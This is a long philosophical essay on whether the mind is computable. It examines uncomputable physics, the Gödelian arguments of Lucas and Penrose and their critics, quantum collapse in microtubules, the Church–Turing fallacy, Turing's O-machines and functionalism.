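If nature does contain exact values, its laws might turn computable values into uncomputable ones. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that the wave equation, which describes how sound and light spread, can do this. They found a starting shape that a program can calculate to any precision, but the wave that develops from it is uncomputable one unit of time later.

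A simplified construction shows how this is possible. A wave in three dimensions starts at rest, and its height depends only on the distance *r* from a central point. If it travels at one metre per second, the part that started one metre away reaches the centre after one second. Because the wave converges from all sides, its height at the centre at that moment is the sum of the starting height and the starting slope at *r* = 1.

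Now build the starting shape out of ripples. If the *n*th program stops when given its own text, and does so at step *s*, add the ripple

2⁻ⁿ⁻ˢ × sin(2ˢ(r − 1))

and let it fade out near the centre. At *r* = 1, this ripple has a height of 0 and a slope of 2⁻ⁿ. To calculate the starting height anywhere to within 2⁻ˢ, a computer needs to run only the first *s* programs for *s* steps, because all the remaining ripples together are smaller than that. So the starting shape is computable. But its slope at *r* = 1 is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all the programs that stop, which is *h*. One second later, the height at the centre is *h*.

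Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong objected in 2002 that this wave could not outdo a Turing machine, because the starting data leave out something that matters. "Computable" here means that a program can calculate the starting heights, but the later wave also depends on the slopes. A program that stops at step 100 adds a ripple less than 10⁻³⁰ metres high, which is far smaller than a proton, yet its slope is as steep as if the program had stopped at once. Two starting shapes that nobody could tell apart by their heights can therefore develop differently. Weihrauch and Zhong proved that the later wave is computable if the data specify the slopes as precisely as the heights. By that standard, the starting data in the example were never computable, since the slope at *r* = 1 was *h* all along. (Pour-El and Richards had themselves found that the uncomputability disappears if one measures the difference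 between two waves by energy.)

The theorem still holds, but the objection removes most of its physical interest. Using the wave to solve the halting problem would require unlimited precision, as would using a rod exactly *h* metres long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theoretical counterexamples of this kind may or may not occur in the actual universe.

### Chaos as an amplifier of digits

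Chaotic systems seem to give distant digits real effects, because tiny differences between their states grow exponentially. In Gisin's example, a number between 0 and 1 doubles at every step and loses any whole part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1. If a number below 1/2 means rain and any other number means sun, the weather after 30 steps depends on the 31st digit of the starting value.

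A difference of 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly the scale at which many physicists expect ordinary ideas of length to break down, would grow to a centimetre in under two minutes if it doubled every second.

But errors would grow just as fast, so a digit that has a large effect doesn't necessarily carry a usable signal. Suppose Maria's eyes add a random error of about a millimetre to the length of a line. If two lines differ by a nanometre, the possible results form two almost identical bell curves. Someone who knew the exact result could guess which line she had seen with about 50.00002% accuracy. Chaos pulls individual values apart, but it stretches both curves in the same way, so their overlap stays the same and the guesses get no better. Gisin notes that the overlap of two probability distributions stays constant in ordinary classical mechanics, and that something similar holds for two possible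 states of an isolated quantum system. Fresh noise at each step can only make the guesses worse, as in the noise theorems.

Pruss imagines stirring a tank of black and white paint forever. Every so often, the paint happens to form a drawing of a Turing machine at some step of a program. With probability one, there is a number *n* such that the first step appears after *n* years, the second after 2*n* years, and so on until the program ends. Each drawing depends causally on the one before. But moving a few specks of paint, too slightly for anyone to see, would probably ruin the next drawing, so Pruss doesn't think the tank is running the program. A thought that depended on the hundredth digit of a voltage in Maria's brain would be just as fragile.

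Gisin and the standard view of classical physics also explain the same chaotic behaviour differently. In a simulation Gisin describes, four starting points within a single pixel soon separate, and two lead to a hot day and two to a cold one. On the standard view, the exact starting point determines which day occurs, while on Gisin's view the outcome is open until chance settles it. Watching the weather can't show which view is correct, because the digits of almost every real number look like the results of coin tosses.

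### What evidence could show

No measurement could confirm that a quantity varies continuously, but particular discrete theories are easier to test. If space were a grid, light of very short wavelength might travel at a slightly different speed from other light. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon of very short wavelength from a gamma-ray burst. It arrived within about a second of the burst's first light, after travelling for about seven billion years. This counts against some grid theories, but a grid without this effect on light could still exist.

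According to Szudzik, the known laws of physics don't appear to describe a universe that is discrete, deterministic and computable, though Konrad Zuse, Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have tried to rewrite them so that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little positive evidence that the universe is a digital computer but calls the view testable in principle. Plato and the Nerd calls such views unfalsifiable, because a noisy observation can convey only finitely many bits. This is true of the bare claim that there is a smallest step somewhere, but a theory that specifies the step and its effects can be falsified.

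Nature could also be continuous and still change in a computable way. Szudzik attributes this hypothesis to the logician Georg Kreisel. On Kreisel's version, a program that receives the starting values to any requested precision can compute every later value to any requested precision. For example, a particle that starts at position *x* and moves at 3 metres per second is at *x* + 3*t* after *t* seconds. A program that receives *x* to any requested precision can compute this position to any requested precision, even if *x* is uncomputable.

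If a brain has only finitely many physical states, anyone who thinks that mental states can't differ unless brains do would have to reject step 2. Computationalism still wouldn't follow, because the mind might depend on what the brain is made of rather than on the computation the brain carries out.

If nature is continuous, Maria's neurons have exact states, but so do the memory chip and the camera. A defender of the argument would still have to show that her mental state varies with every digit. On a quantum theory of consciousness, mental states might depend on exact quantum amplitudes, but then the rest of her brain could not reliably distinguish most of those states.

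## Arguments from Gödel's theorem for an uncomputable mind

The other main argument for an uncomputable mind is based on what people can prove rather than what they can perceive. Its defenders claim that, for any given computer program, mathematicians can establish truths that the program cannot, so the mind must carry out an uncomputable process.

### What Gödel proved

In 1931 Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a program to check any proof. A program can therefore print every theorem of the system if it runs forever. One example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms include the statement that adding 1 to a whole number never gives 0. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and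 its negation.

The logician Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that one can restate the theorem in terms of programs, and that the proof then resembles the one about the halting problem. Given a formal system F, one can write a program A that reads the text of any program and goes through F's proofs one by one, looking for a proof that the program never stops when given its own text. A stops if it finds such a proof and otherwise searches forever.

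Suppose A is given its own text. If A stopped, F would have proved that A never stops. But whenever a program stops, F can also prove that it does, because the record of the run is a proof. F would then have proved a statement and its opposite. So if F is consistent, A never stops when given its own text. F can't prove this, because A would find the proof and stop.

The statement that A never stops when given its own text is a Gödel sentence of F, written G(F). (Gödel's original sentence amounted to "F does not prove this sentence".) The argument in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F proves that *if* F is consistent, G(F) is true. If F also proved that F is consistent, it would prove G(F), which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

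### Gödel's disjunction

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs the reasoning behind a cautious conclusion about minds that Gödel drew in a 1951 lecture. The reasoning concerns an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and proves only truths. This is a drastic idealisation, since most of the logical truths such a person is supposed to know contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

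Suppose a machine proved exactly the statements that the ideal mathematician can prove. Everything it proved would be true, so it would be consistent. Its Gödel sentence would then be true, but the machine couldn't prove it. The mathematician therefore couldn't prove the sentence either, and couldn't disprove it, because it is true. So no human proof could ever settle it.

Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both. The unsolvable problems would include questions about whole-number solutions to equations.

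He did not claim to have shown which alternative holds. He accepted that a machine equivalent to the ideal mathematician might exist, but argued that nobody could then know with mathematical certainty that everything it proved was true. Anyone who knew that would also know that the machine was consistent, and so could prove its Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove.

Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but a stronger system that also deals with sets of numbers can. A system that deals with sets of sets of numbers can prove the consistency of that one, and so on. A program can list the theorems of every system in this sequence, so being able to move to the next system doesn't show that people can always go further than any machine. The combined list has its own Gödel sentence, and people would need an idea from outside the sequence to prove it.

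Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. Sieg reports that Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians, and Gödel argued for the mind's superiority again in his 1972 note on states of mind. He thought a proof of that superiority might become possible once somebody resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth in "this sentence is false".

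Gödel also thought that both alternatives count against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to surpass the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. If there are unsolvable mathematical problems, he argued, mathematics can't be our creation, because creators know everything about what they create. The second inference is weak, since whoever fixed the rules of chess did not thereby know how a perfectly played game would end.

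Koellner wrote down axioms for truth, for machine provability and for what an ideal mathematician can prove, and showed that Gödel's disjunction follows from them. Results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson imply that the same axioms can't prove that the mind surpasses every machine. But Koellner's proof is convincing only if the idealisation behind the axioms is sound. Avron (2020) doubts that there is a consensus in favour of the disjunction and lists several logicians who have criticised it.

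### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas went further than Gödel in 1961. His conclusion, as *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) reports it, was that minds are essentially different from machines. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that some machine is an adequate model of a mathematician's mind.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it can't produce its own Gödel sentence.
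3. The mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, whichever machine it is.

The problem is in step 3. The mathematician and the machine can both prove that the machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician also has to know that the machine is consistent. That may be easy for Peano arithmetic, but a machine that modelled a human mind might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it would ever contradict itself.

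Lucas could answer that if the machine models the mathematician, and the mathematician is consistent, then so is the machine. This answer requires us to know that our own reasoning is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that the argument fails if we can't establish this.

*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by arguments of this kind but disagree about what is wrong with them.

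### Whether we can know that our reasoning is sound

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first argued for a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians don't establish truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts this conclusion but thinks it doesn't threaten computationalism, because mathematicians might be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they can't know to be sound.

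According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing suggested giving up consistency as the obvious way around Gödel's theorem. People do make mistakes. Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, and Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years.

In a long reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) argued that mathematicians' ability to correct their errors shows that they have access to an ideal standard of proof, and that his argument from Gödel's theorem concerns this ideal. He added that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it.

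The history of corrected errors is good evidence that mathematicians' methods are reliable. But a computer could collect the same kind of evidence about itself, by checking its theorems against each other for years and finding no contradiction. Gödel's second theorem only prevents it from *proving* its consistency. So if knowing that we are consistent means having good grounds for confidence, a computer can know this about itself too, and if it means having a proof, there is no evidence that we know it.

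Penrose considers the second option, a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound, very far-fetched. Our ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, he argues, so natural selection is unlikely to have given them an algorithm that gets it right. He thinks that selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational. But a general ability could also be computational. For example, a short program that lists the consequences of a few axioms will reach theorems that its author never thought of.

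He also argued that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it, even if the finished robot was too complicated to understand. From those procedures they could work out a formal system that captures the robot's beliefs. But knowing how a machine came about doesn't reveal whether everything it will ever assert is true. Engineers know exactly how they train a neural network and still have to check its answers. (Penrose doubted that a computer-controlled robot could converse as easily as the fictional one in his book. Chatbots now do, though his logical argument doesn't depend on that prediction.)

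Chalmers raises a related objection to Penrose's assumption that we could inspect the axioms and rules of our own algorithm and see that each is valid. One can convert any machine that produces statements into a set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as a simulation of the whole brain. People could use such rules reliably without being able to see that they are valid.

The physicist Henry Stapp raised two further objections in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*. Penrose assumes that a single program, given any problem about whether a program stops, could carry out whatever reasoning people would use to solve it. Stapp replies that computationalism only requires each piece of reasoning to be some computation. He says it does not require a single rule connecting each problem with the reasoning that solves it, and he calls the idea of such a rule "mind-boggling".

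This objection isn't convincing. If a brain is a computer, the program that simulates the brain and takes the problem as its input is such a rule. One rule can also cover many problems. For example, a program that searches through all the proofs of Peano arithmetic will eventually solve every problem that Peano arithmetic can solve.

Stapp's other objection is better. Suppose the brain follows mechanical rules that nobody knows in detail. A superhuman mind that knew the rules could construct a particular program that never stops, though no brain following those rules could prove this. A human mathematician who doesn't know the rules can conclude only that such a program exists, but can't identify it. Penrose hasn't shown that a computational brain couldn't reach this much weaker conclusion. Stapp was not among the nine critics Penrose answered in 1996, but Penrose's case against unknowable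 algorithms applies to this objection too.

### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect an algorithm. Most critics missed it, and Chalmers considers it much better than the first. A mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that the formal system F captures all my methods of proof, or "I am F" for short.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F" to F, the resulting system, F′, is sound too.
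3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just established G(F′) by using my own methods and the assumption that I am F. These are exactly the resources of F′, so F′ can prove it after all.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers, drawing on ideas of Daryl McCullough, found that the premise "my methods are sound" leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that the mind is a formal system. The contradiction arises when a thinker who is certain that she never believes anything false considers the sentence L, "I do not believe L". If she believed L, L would be false, so she concludes that she doesn't believe L. But that conclusion is L itself, so she now believes L, which makes it false. This contradicts her certainty that she never believes anything false.

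Chalmers blames the contradiction in Penrose's argument on the claim to know one's own soundness, not on the assumption that the mind is a formal system, because the contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a computer. He concludes that we may be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose replied that the trouble comes from letting a thinker make assertions about everything. He restricts the argument to statements that a particular program never stops, such as G(F). A being that announced all the true statements of this kind and nothing else could privately trust itself without contradiction, because it would not be allowed to announce L. For a computable thinker, however, "I never announce this" amounts to a statement that some program never stops, so only a computable thinker would face the contradiction.

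This reply shows that some kinds of self-trust are harmless, but Penrose's argument needs more than that. The supposition "I am F" isn't a statement that some program never stops, and the mathematician has to trust the reasoning that follows from it. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner found that the argument requires notions of truth and provability that apply to statements which are themselves about truth and provability. Paradoxes like L arise with such notions, which is why Gödel thought a proof would have to wait until those paradoxes were resolved.

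*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* gives another reason to be suspicious of Penrose's argument. Penrose uses a procedure that turns a machine's description into a sentence the machine can't prove. That procedure is itself an algorithm, so it is an odd way to show that people do something no algorithm can.

Feferman found a number of technical mistakes in the book. For example, Penrose claimed that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to it always produces another consistent system. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this system, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the axiom. But adding the statement that the new system is consistent makes it inconsistent, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent,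 which contradicts the axiom. Consistency is therefore much weaker than soundness, and consistent reasoning may still be untrustworthy.

Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman agreed that they didn't by themselves undermine Penrose's case, but he had wider objections. Penrose tied our knowledge of soundness to a belief in abstract mathematical objects such as infinite sets. Feferman pointed out that logicians can often justify a system's consistency instead by reducing it to that of a system they have better reason to accept. Penrose answered that he needed only the view that a program either stops or doesn't, whatever people think about infinite sets.

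Feferman was convinced that computational models of the mind are extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration, not by searching mechanically through every possible proof. But he thought Gödel's theorem did not strengthen this conviction. He also quoted the logician George Boolos, who objected that it isn't clear what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine. This objection also applies to arguments that the mind is not a machine, since they need a definite meaning for the claim they deny.

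### Bringsjord and Zenzen's hypercomputing minds

In their 2003 book *Superminds*, Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen use other arguments to reach a similar conclusion, that people are hypercomputers. One of their arguments is that mathematicians reason about infinitely long formulas, which no Turing machine can write out. But mathematicians can't write them out either, and their proofs about such formulas are finite texts that a program can check.

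In 2006 Bringsjord and several colleagues offered an argument based on the busy beaver function. In one version, BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols that eventually stops when started on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 an international collaboration proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. No program can compute the whole function. If one could, we could tell whether any such machine stops by running it for BB(*n*) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop, and no program can do this for every machine. Bringsjord's group argued that people who know one value can eventually find the next, so people could in principle find them all.

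The argument's weak point is its claim that people can always find the next value. Logicians have built a Turing machine with fewer than 800 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. Anyone who found the value for that number of states could use it to work out whether those axioms are consistent, which can't be determined from the axioms alone. So the argument assumes that people can always find correct new axioms when the existing ones are not enough, which Gödel believed but couldn't prove.

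Syropoulos (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, mentions Bringsjord and Zenzen's view with some sympathy and observes that expert programmers can often tell whether a simple program will loop forever. Computers can often do this too; the halting theorem only rules out a program that gets every case right.

### Quantum collapse in the brain

If the mind carries out an uncomputable process, something in the brain must make that possible. Penrose (1990) argued that it must be a process physics has yet to describe, at the boundary between the quantum behaviour of atoms and the ordinary behaviour of objects like cricket balls. He pointed out that a law of nature could be mathematically exact but not computable.

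In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of two places, but a measurement finds it in only one of them. Penrose proposes that superpositions also collapse by themselves, because of gravity, after a time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E

E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass, and ħ is the same constant as in the Bekenstein bound. More mass means a larger E and a faster collapse. For a superposition to last 25 milliseconds, E would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

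Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that such collapses happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. The protein molecules can take different shapes, and a great many of them, across thousands of cells, would enter a joint superposition of shapes. The superposition would collapse to a single arrangement, altering the connections between cells. Penrose said in 1996 that the choice of arrangement, rather than the timing of the collapse, would probably be uncomputable.

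Penrose conceded that the theory governing this selection had yet to be discovered. In a closely related scheme proposed by the physicist Lajos Diósi, the selection is random. Randomness doesn't help the argument, because coin tosses don't let a Turing machine compute any function it couldn't compute without them. Standard quantum mechanics doesn't help either, since a Turing machine can calculate its probabilities, however slowly. So even if microtubules behaved exactly as Hameroff and Penrose suggest, the mind would be uncomputable only if the undiscovered law were uncomputable.

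Penrose also noted that his argument applies to more than computers. A machine with access to the box whose lamp answers the halting problem would have its own Gödel sentence, so his reasoning implies that the mind isn't such a machine either, nor one with a more powerful box. He took this to show how mysterious understanding is. The result also supports Chalmers's diagnosis, because an argument that rules out so many different kinds of mind probably has a fault unrelated to computation.

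The physicist Max Tegmark raised a physical objection in 2000. Collisions with surrounding molecules quickly destroy the relationship between the parts of a superposition, a process known as decoherence. Tegmark calculated that in a warm, wet brain this would happen at least ten billion times faster than nerve cells fire or microtubules operate. Hameroff and two colleagues replied that he had assumed superpositions over much larger distances than their theory requires. They estimated that the superpositions would last about ten million times longer than Tegmark had calculated, but still far less than 25 milliseconds. They suggested that ordered water and other features of the cell might shield the microtubules and make the superpositions last longer.

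Later experiments have found quantum effects in living matter. From 2007 onwards, physicists reported signs of superposition in the molecules that plants and bacteria use to capture light, eventually near body temperature. But these signals lasted less than a trillionth of a second, and later studies attributed much of them to ordinary molecular vibrations.

In 2024 a group led by Michael Wiest at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but it doesn't show that quantum effects are involved.

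Other physicists have tested gravitational collapse itself. Diósi's version implies that collapsing particles give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for it with a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and reported in 2021 that they had ruled out the simplest form of the model. Penrose's proposal is harder to test in this way, because it specifies how long a superposition lasts but not how it collapses. None of these experiments tested for uncomputability.

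### Undecidability and a theory of everything

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, extend the argument from minds to the universe. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms that can express arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, some truths in the theory's language cannot be proved from its axioms. They take these truths to include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They cite Lucas and Penrose for the claim that a non-algorithmic kind of understanding can reach such truths.

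To capture this understanding, they add to the theory a set of truths that no program can list, and suggest that something in nature corresponds to this set. A computer simulation could then reproduce only the algorithmic part of physics, so they conclude that the universe can't be a simulation.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that this confuses what one can prove about a system with what the system does. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down, but any laptop can run the game, because computing the next step doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will settle down. A universe could be just as unpredictable in the long run and still be easy to compute one step at a time.

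This reply seems right. Faizal and colleagues also point to real undecidability results in physics. For instance, no algorithm can decide in general whether a quantum material has an energy gap, a minimum energy needed to disturb its lowest-energy state. But that result applies to materials of unlimited size, and a computer can in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite piece. To show that a simulation must fail, they would need a process in nature whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question. They assume such a process when they add the unprintable list, but give no evidence for it.

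### Proving and perceiving

If Penrose is right, no program could produce exactly the statements that ideal mathematicians can prove, so the mind carries out an uncomputable process. The argument from perceiving real numbers would show only that Maria has uncomputable states.

A mind could have uncomputable states without being able to carry out an uncomputable process, and vice versa. Having a different mental state for every possible length of a pencil line would not help someone prove a Gödel sentence, and a mind that could solve the halting problem might still distinguish only a few hundred lengths.

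The finite-resolution reply is effective against the argument from perception but doesn't affect the Gödelian one, because proofs are finite strings of symbols that anyone can tell apart without perceiving tiny differences. The theorems about noise do affect the Gödelian argument. They rule out an uncomputable process in any brain that meets their conditions, even one with exact real-valued connections, which is one reason Penrose needs new physics.

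Human behavior can't directly support either kind of argument. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to Penrose that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program would produce the same output. Penrose replied that our observations of the planets are also finite, yet nobody concludes that a list of them is as good as a theory. That is a fair reply, but astronomers prefer a theory of gravity to a list because the theory predicts new observations. An uncomputable theory of the mind would have to do the same, and Penrose's unknown law of collapse makes no predictions yet.

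## Whether functionalism needs Turing-computable states

If Maria did have a different mental state for every exact length between 10 and 11 centimetres, so that almost all of these states were uncomputable, which theories of mind would we have to reject?

If there are uncountably many mental states, that would be a problem for computationalism, if computationalism means that a Turing machine could carry out the computation that makes something a mind. It would also refute one early form of functionalism. In 1967 Hilary Putnam compared the mind to a machine that has finitely many states and moves between them with fixed probabilities. But most functionalists now claim only that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is, and they set no limit on how finely those causes and effects can vary.

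### Causal roles that depend on exact values

Suppose a quantity in Maria's visual system always matches the exact length of the line in front of her, and sets a quantity in her memory to exactly half that value. (Real neurons are far too noisy for this.) A line of 10.1 centimetres then produces 10.1 in her visual system and 5.05 in her memory. A line of 10.1000001 centimetres produces 10.1000001 and 5.05000005. The two visual states have different causes and effects, so a functionalist can count them as different mental states.

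A single law can cover uncountably many causal roles, though nobody could describe them one at a time. One such law is that, for every length *x*, a line of length *x* puts Maria in state S(*x*), and S(*x*) sets the quantity in her memory to *x*/2. Physicists similarly use one equation for the path of a ball that could start from any of uncountably many points. Halving a number is computable, so a functionalist could accept these uncomputable states without accepting any uncomputable process.

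Some functionalists would find uncomputable mental states harder to accept than others would. Michael Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* contrasts mainstream functionalists, who think that the detailed processing inside a brain matters, with input-output functionalists, who care only about how the signals a brain sends to the body depend on the signals it receives. For an input-output functionalist, the exact value in Maria's memory would matter only if it eventually affected what her motor neurons do.

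Pelczar illustrates the contrast with Blockhead, a thought experiment originally from Ned Block. A computer with a vast set of spreadsheets replaces someone's brain. The first column of each sheet lists possible states of the sense organs, the second gives the body's response, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves as before. Input-output functionalists think this system has a mind, while mainstream functionalists think it may not. But the thought experiment works only if a list can include every relevant state of the sense organs. If each exact length on the retina called for its own response, the sheets would need uncountably many rows, which no spreadsheet could hold.

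### The Church–Turing fallacy

Philosophers have often assumed that if a mind works in a lawful way, a Turing machine must be able to imitate it. Their usual reason is the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out with paper and pencil by following exact rules that require no insight. Turing was defending this claim in his argument about states of mind and squared paper.

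The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), distinguishes it from two bolder claims that often go by the same name. He calls them Thesis M and Thesis S:

- Thesis M: a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can compute from finite data and a finite program.
- Thesis S: a Turing machine can simulate any process that has a mathematical description.

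Neither thesis follows from the Church–Turing thesis, because a machine might have a part that does something no person could work out with pencil and paper. The box whose lamp shows whether a program will ever stop would be such a machine. It can be described mathematically, so Thesis S is false if it covers every process that anyone can describe. Whether Thesis S is true of the processes that the laws of nature allow is an open empirical question, and so is whether the corresponding version of Thesis M is true.

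In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland (1998) used the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the belief that the Church–Turing thesis, or something that Turing or Church proved, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. He found it on both sides of the debate about thinking machines. The philosopher John Searle inferred from the thesis that a digital computer could simulate a brain as it simulates the weather. His opponents Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results show that a computer with the right program and enough memory can compute any rule-governed function. But no computer can follow the rule "yes if the program stops, no if it doesn't" in every case, even though the rule is clear.

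Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, suggests that the earliest example may be a 1951 passage by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a finite neural network can do anything that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Piccinini accepts one argument from the Church–Turing thesis to a claim about brains. If what neurons do is computation in the everyday mathematical sense, then a Turing machine can compute the same functions. But a computationalist still has to establish that neurons compute in this sense, and the thesis gives no support for that premise.

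Appealing to physics doesn't establish computationalism either. Piccinini distinguishes a modest physical version of the Church-Turing thesis from a bold one. The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a computing mechanism can compute, which leaves open whether the brain is a computing mechanism. The bold version covers everything that physical systems do, including what brains do, but truly random processes are counterexamples to it. Even if it were true, it would apply to rivers and rocks as much as to brains, and computationalists wanted computation to explain what is special about minds. Piccinini calls a proof of computationalism by this route a Pyrrhic victory.

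The same reasoning protects the computationalist from an easy refutation. If the length of a steel rod is uncomputable, that may be a problem for the bold version, but the computationalist doesn't need that version.

### Narrow and wide mechanism

Someone who thinks the mind is a machine doesn't have to think it is a Turing machine. Copeland distinguishes narrow mechanism, the view that the mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, from wide mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine of some kind, possibly one that no Turing machine can imitate.

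His main example comes from Turing himself, who described "O-machines" in his doctoral thesis of 1938. An O-machine is a Turing machine with at least one extra basic operation, which a black box called an oracle carries out. When the program needs the oracle, the machine does the following:

1. It writes a number on its tape, with a special marker at each end.
2. It enters a special "call" state, which passes the number to the oracle.
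3. The oracle puts the machine into one of two states, depending on whether the answer is yes or no.
4. The program carries on from there.

An oracle machine whose oracle solves the halting problem is the box with the keypad and the lamp, connected to an ordinary computer. It can also answer questions that aren't about programs, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The computer could write a program that searches for an exception and stops if it finds one, and then ask the oracle whether that program stops. Turing didn't explain how an oracle could work, but he hadn't explained how to build a Turing machine in 1936 either.

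An O-machine is a digital computer by most standards. It has a finite program and works step by step on separate symbols. Its description also leaves open what it is made of, just as a Turing machine's does, so Copeland concludes that functionalism would be vindicated if the brain turned out to be one. His paper sets out five possibilities:

| Is the brain a computing machine? | What could simulate it? | Example |
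| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | A Turing machine | Ordinary computationalism |
| No | A Turing machine | Searle's comparison with the weather |
| Yes | An O-machine, but no Turing machine | A brain that contains an oracle |
| No | An O-machine, but no Turing machine | An uncomputable process that isn't a computation |
| No | Neither | Penrose's view, in its strongest form |

Copeland also points out that Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't work against O-machines. In the argument, a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following a program by hand, which is supposed to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The person must be able to carry out every step of the program, but nobody can carry out an oracle's step by hand.

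This shows that the third and fourth rows are coherent. But Piccinini, who extends the term "wide mechanism" to brains that don't compute at all, sees little reason to expect that neurons have access to the exotic physics that designs for hypercomputers require. The noise theorems are further evidence against an oracle in the brain, but only for brains that meet the theorems' conditions.

O-machines don't help with the argument from perception either. The oracle answers yes or no, so a finite string of symbols still describes the machine's configuration at any moment, and the machine has only countably many configurations. If step 2 is true, Maria's mind has too many states for either an O-machine or a Turing machine, even though none of those states lets her solve a problem that a Turing machine can't.

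To accommodate her, wide mechanism has to include machines that work on continuous quantities. Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation* (1997) includes them. On his account, a computing machine needs a way of representing inputs and outputs, some basic operations, and a way of carrying out those operations in a fixed order, feeding the result of one into the next. This definition doesn't require the quantities to be digital or the operations to be ones a person could perform. A system that halves exact lengths could qualify, so a mind with uncountably many states could be a computer in Copeland's sense.

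### What a digital copy would share with Maria

Functionalism can therefore survive uncomputable states, but they would weaken one of its attractions, the idea that the same mind could run on different materials, including silicon chips. If Maria's mental states depended on exact values, a digital copy of her could only approximate them.

The approximation could be very good. Computers usually store a quantity such as 10.1 in 64 binary digits, which would give the copy about 560 trillion states for values between 10 and 11, where Maria had a continuum. If the values are in centimetres, neighbouring ones are about a hundredth of a proton's width apart.

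On a strict reading of functionalism, the copy might not share any of those states with Maria, because a state's causal role includes what would have happened if things had been slightly different. Any change in the line, however tiny, would have changed the imaginary Maria's state, but most changes of a thousandth of a proton's width would not have changed the copy's. So the copy's state for a line of exactly 10.5 centimetres has a slightly different role from hers, even though 10.5 is a computable number that the copy stores perfectly.

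Few functionalists would want to be that strict, since no two human brains have exactly the same organisation. On Pelczar's definition of mainstream functionalism, systems with similar organisation have correspondingly similar mental properties, so the copy's experience of the line would be almost the same as Maria's. The copy would not be an exact duplicate of Maria's mind, but that is no reason to deny that a digital machine could have a mind.

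Chalmers has a stronger reply. Noise in the brain limits the precision that can matter to how it works. A discrete system more precise than that limit will do everything that matters in the same way, even if the brain is continuous.

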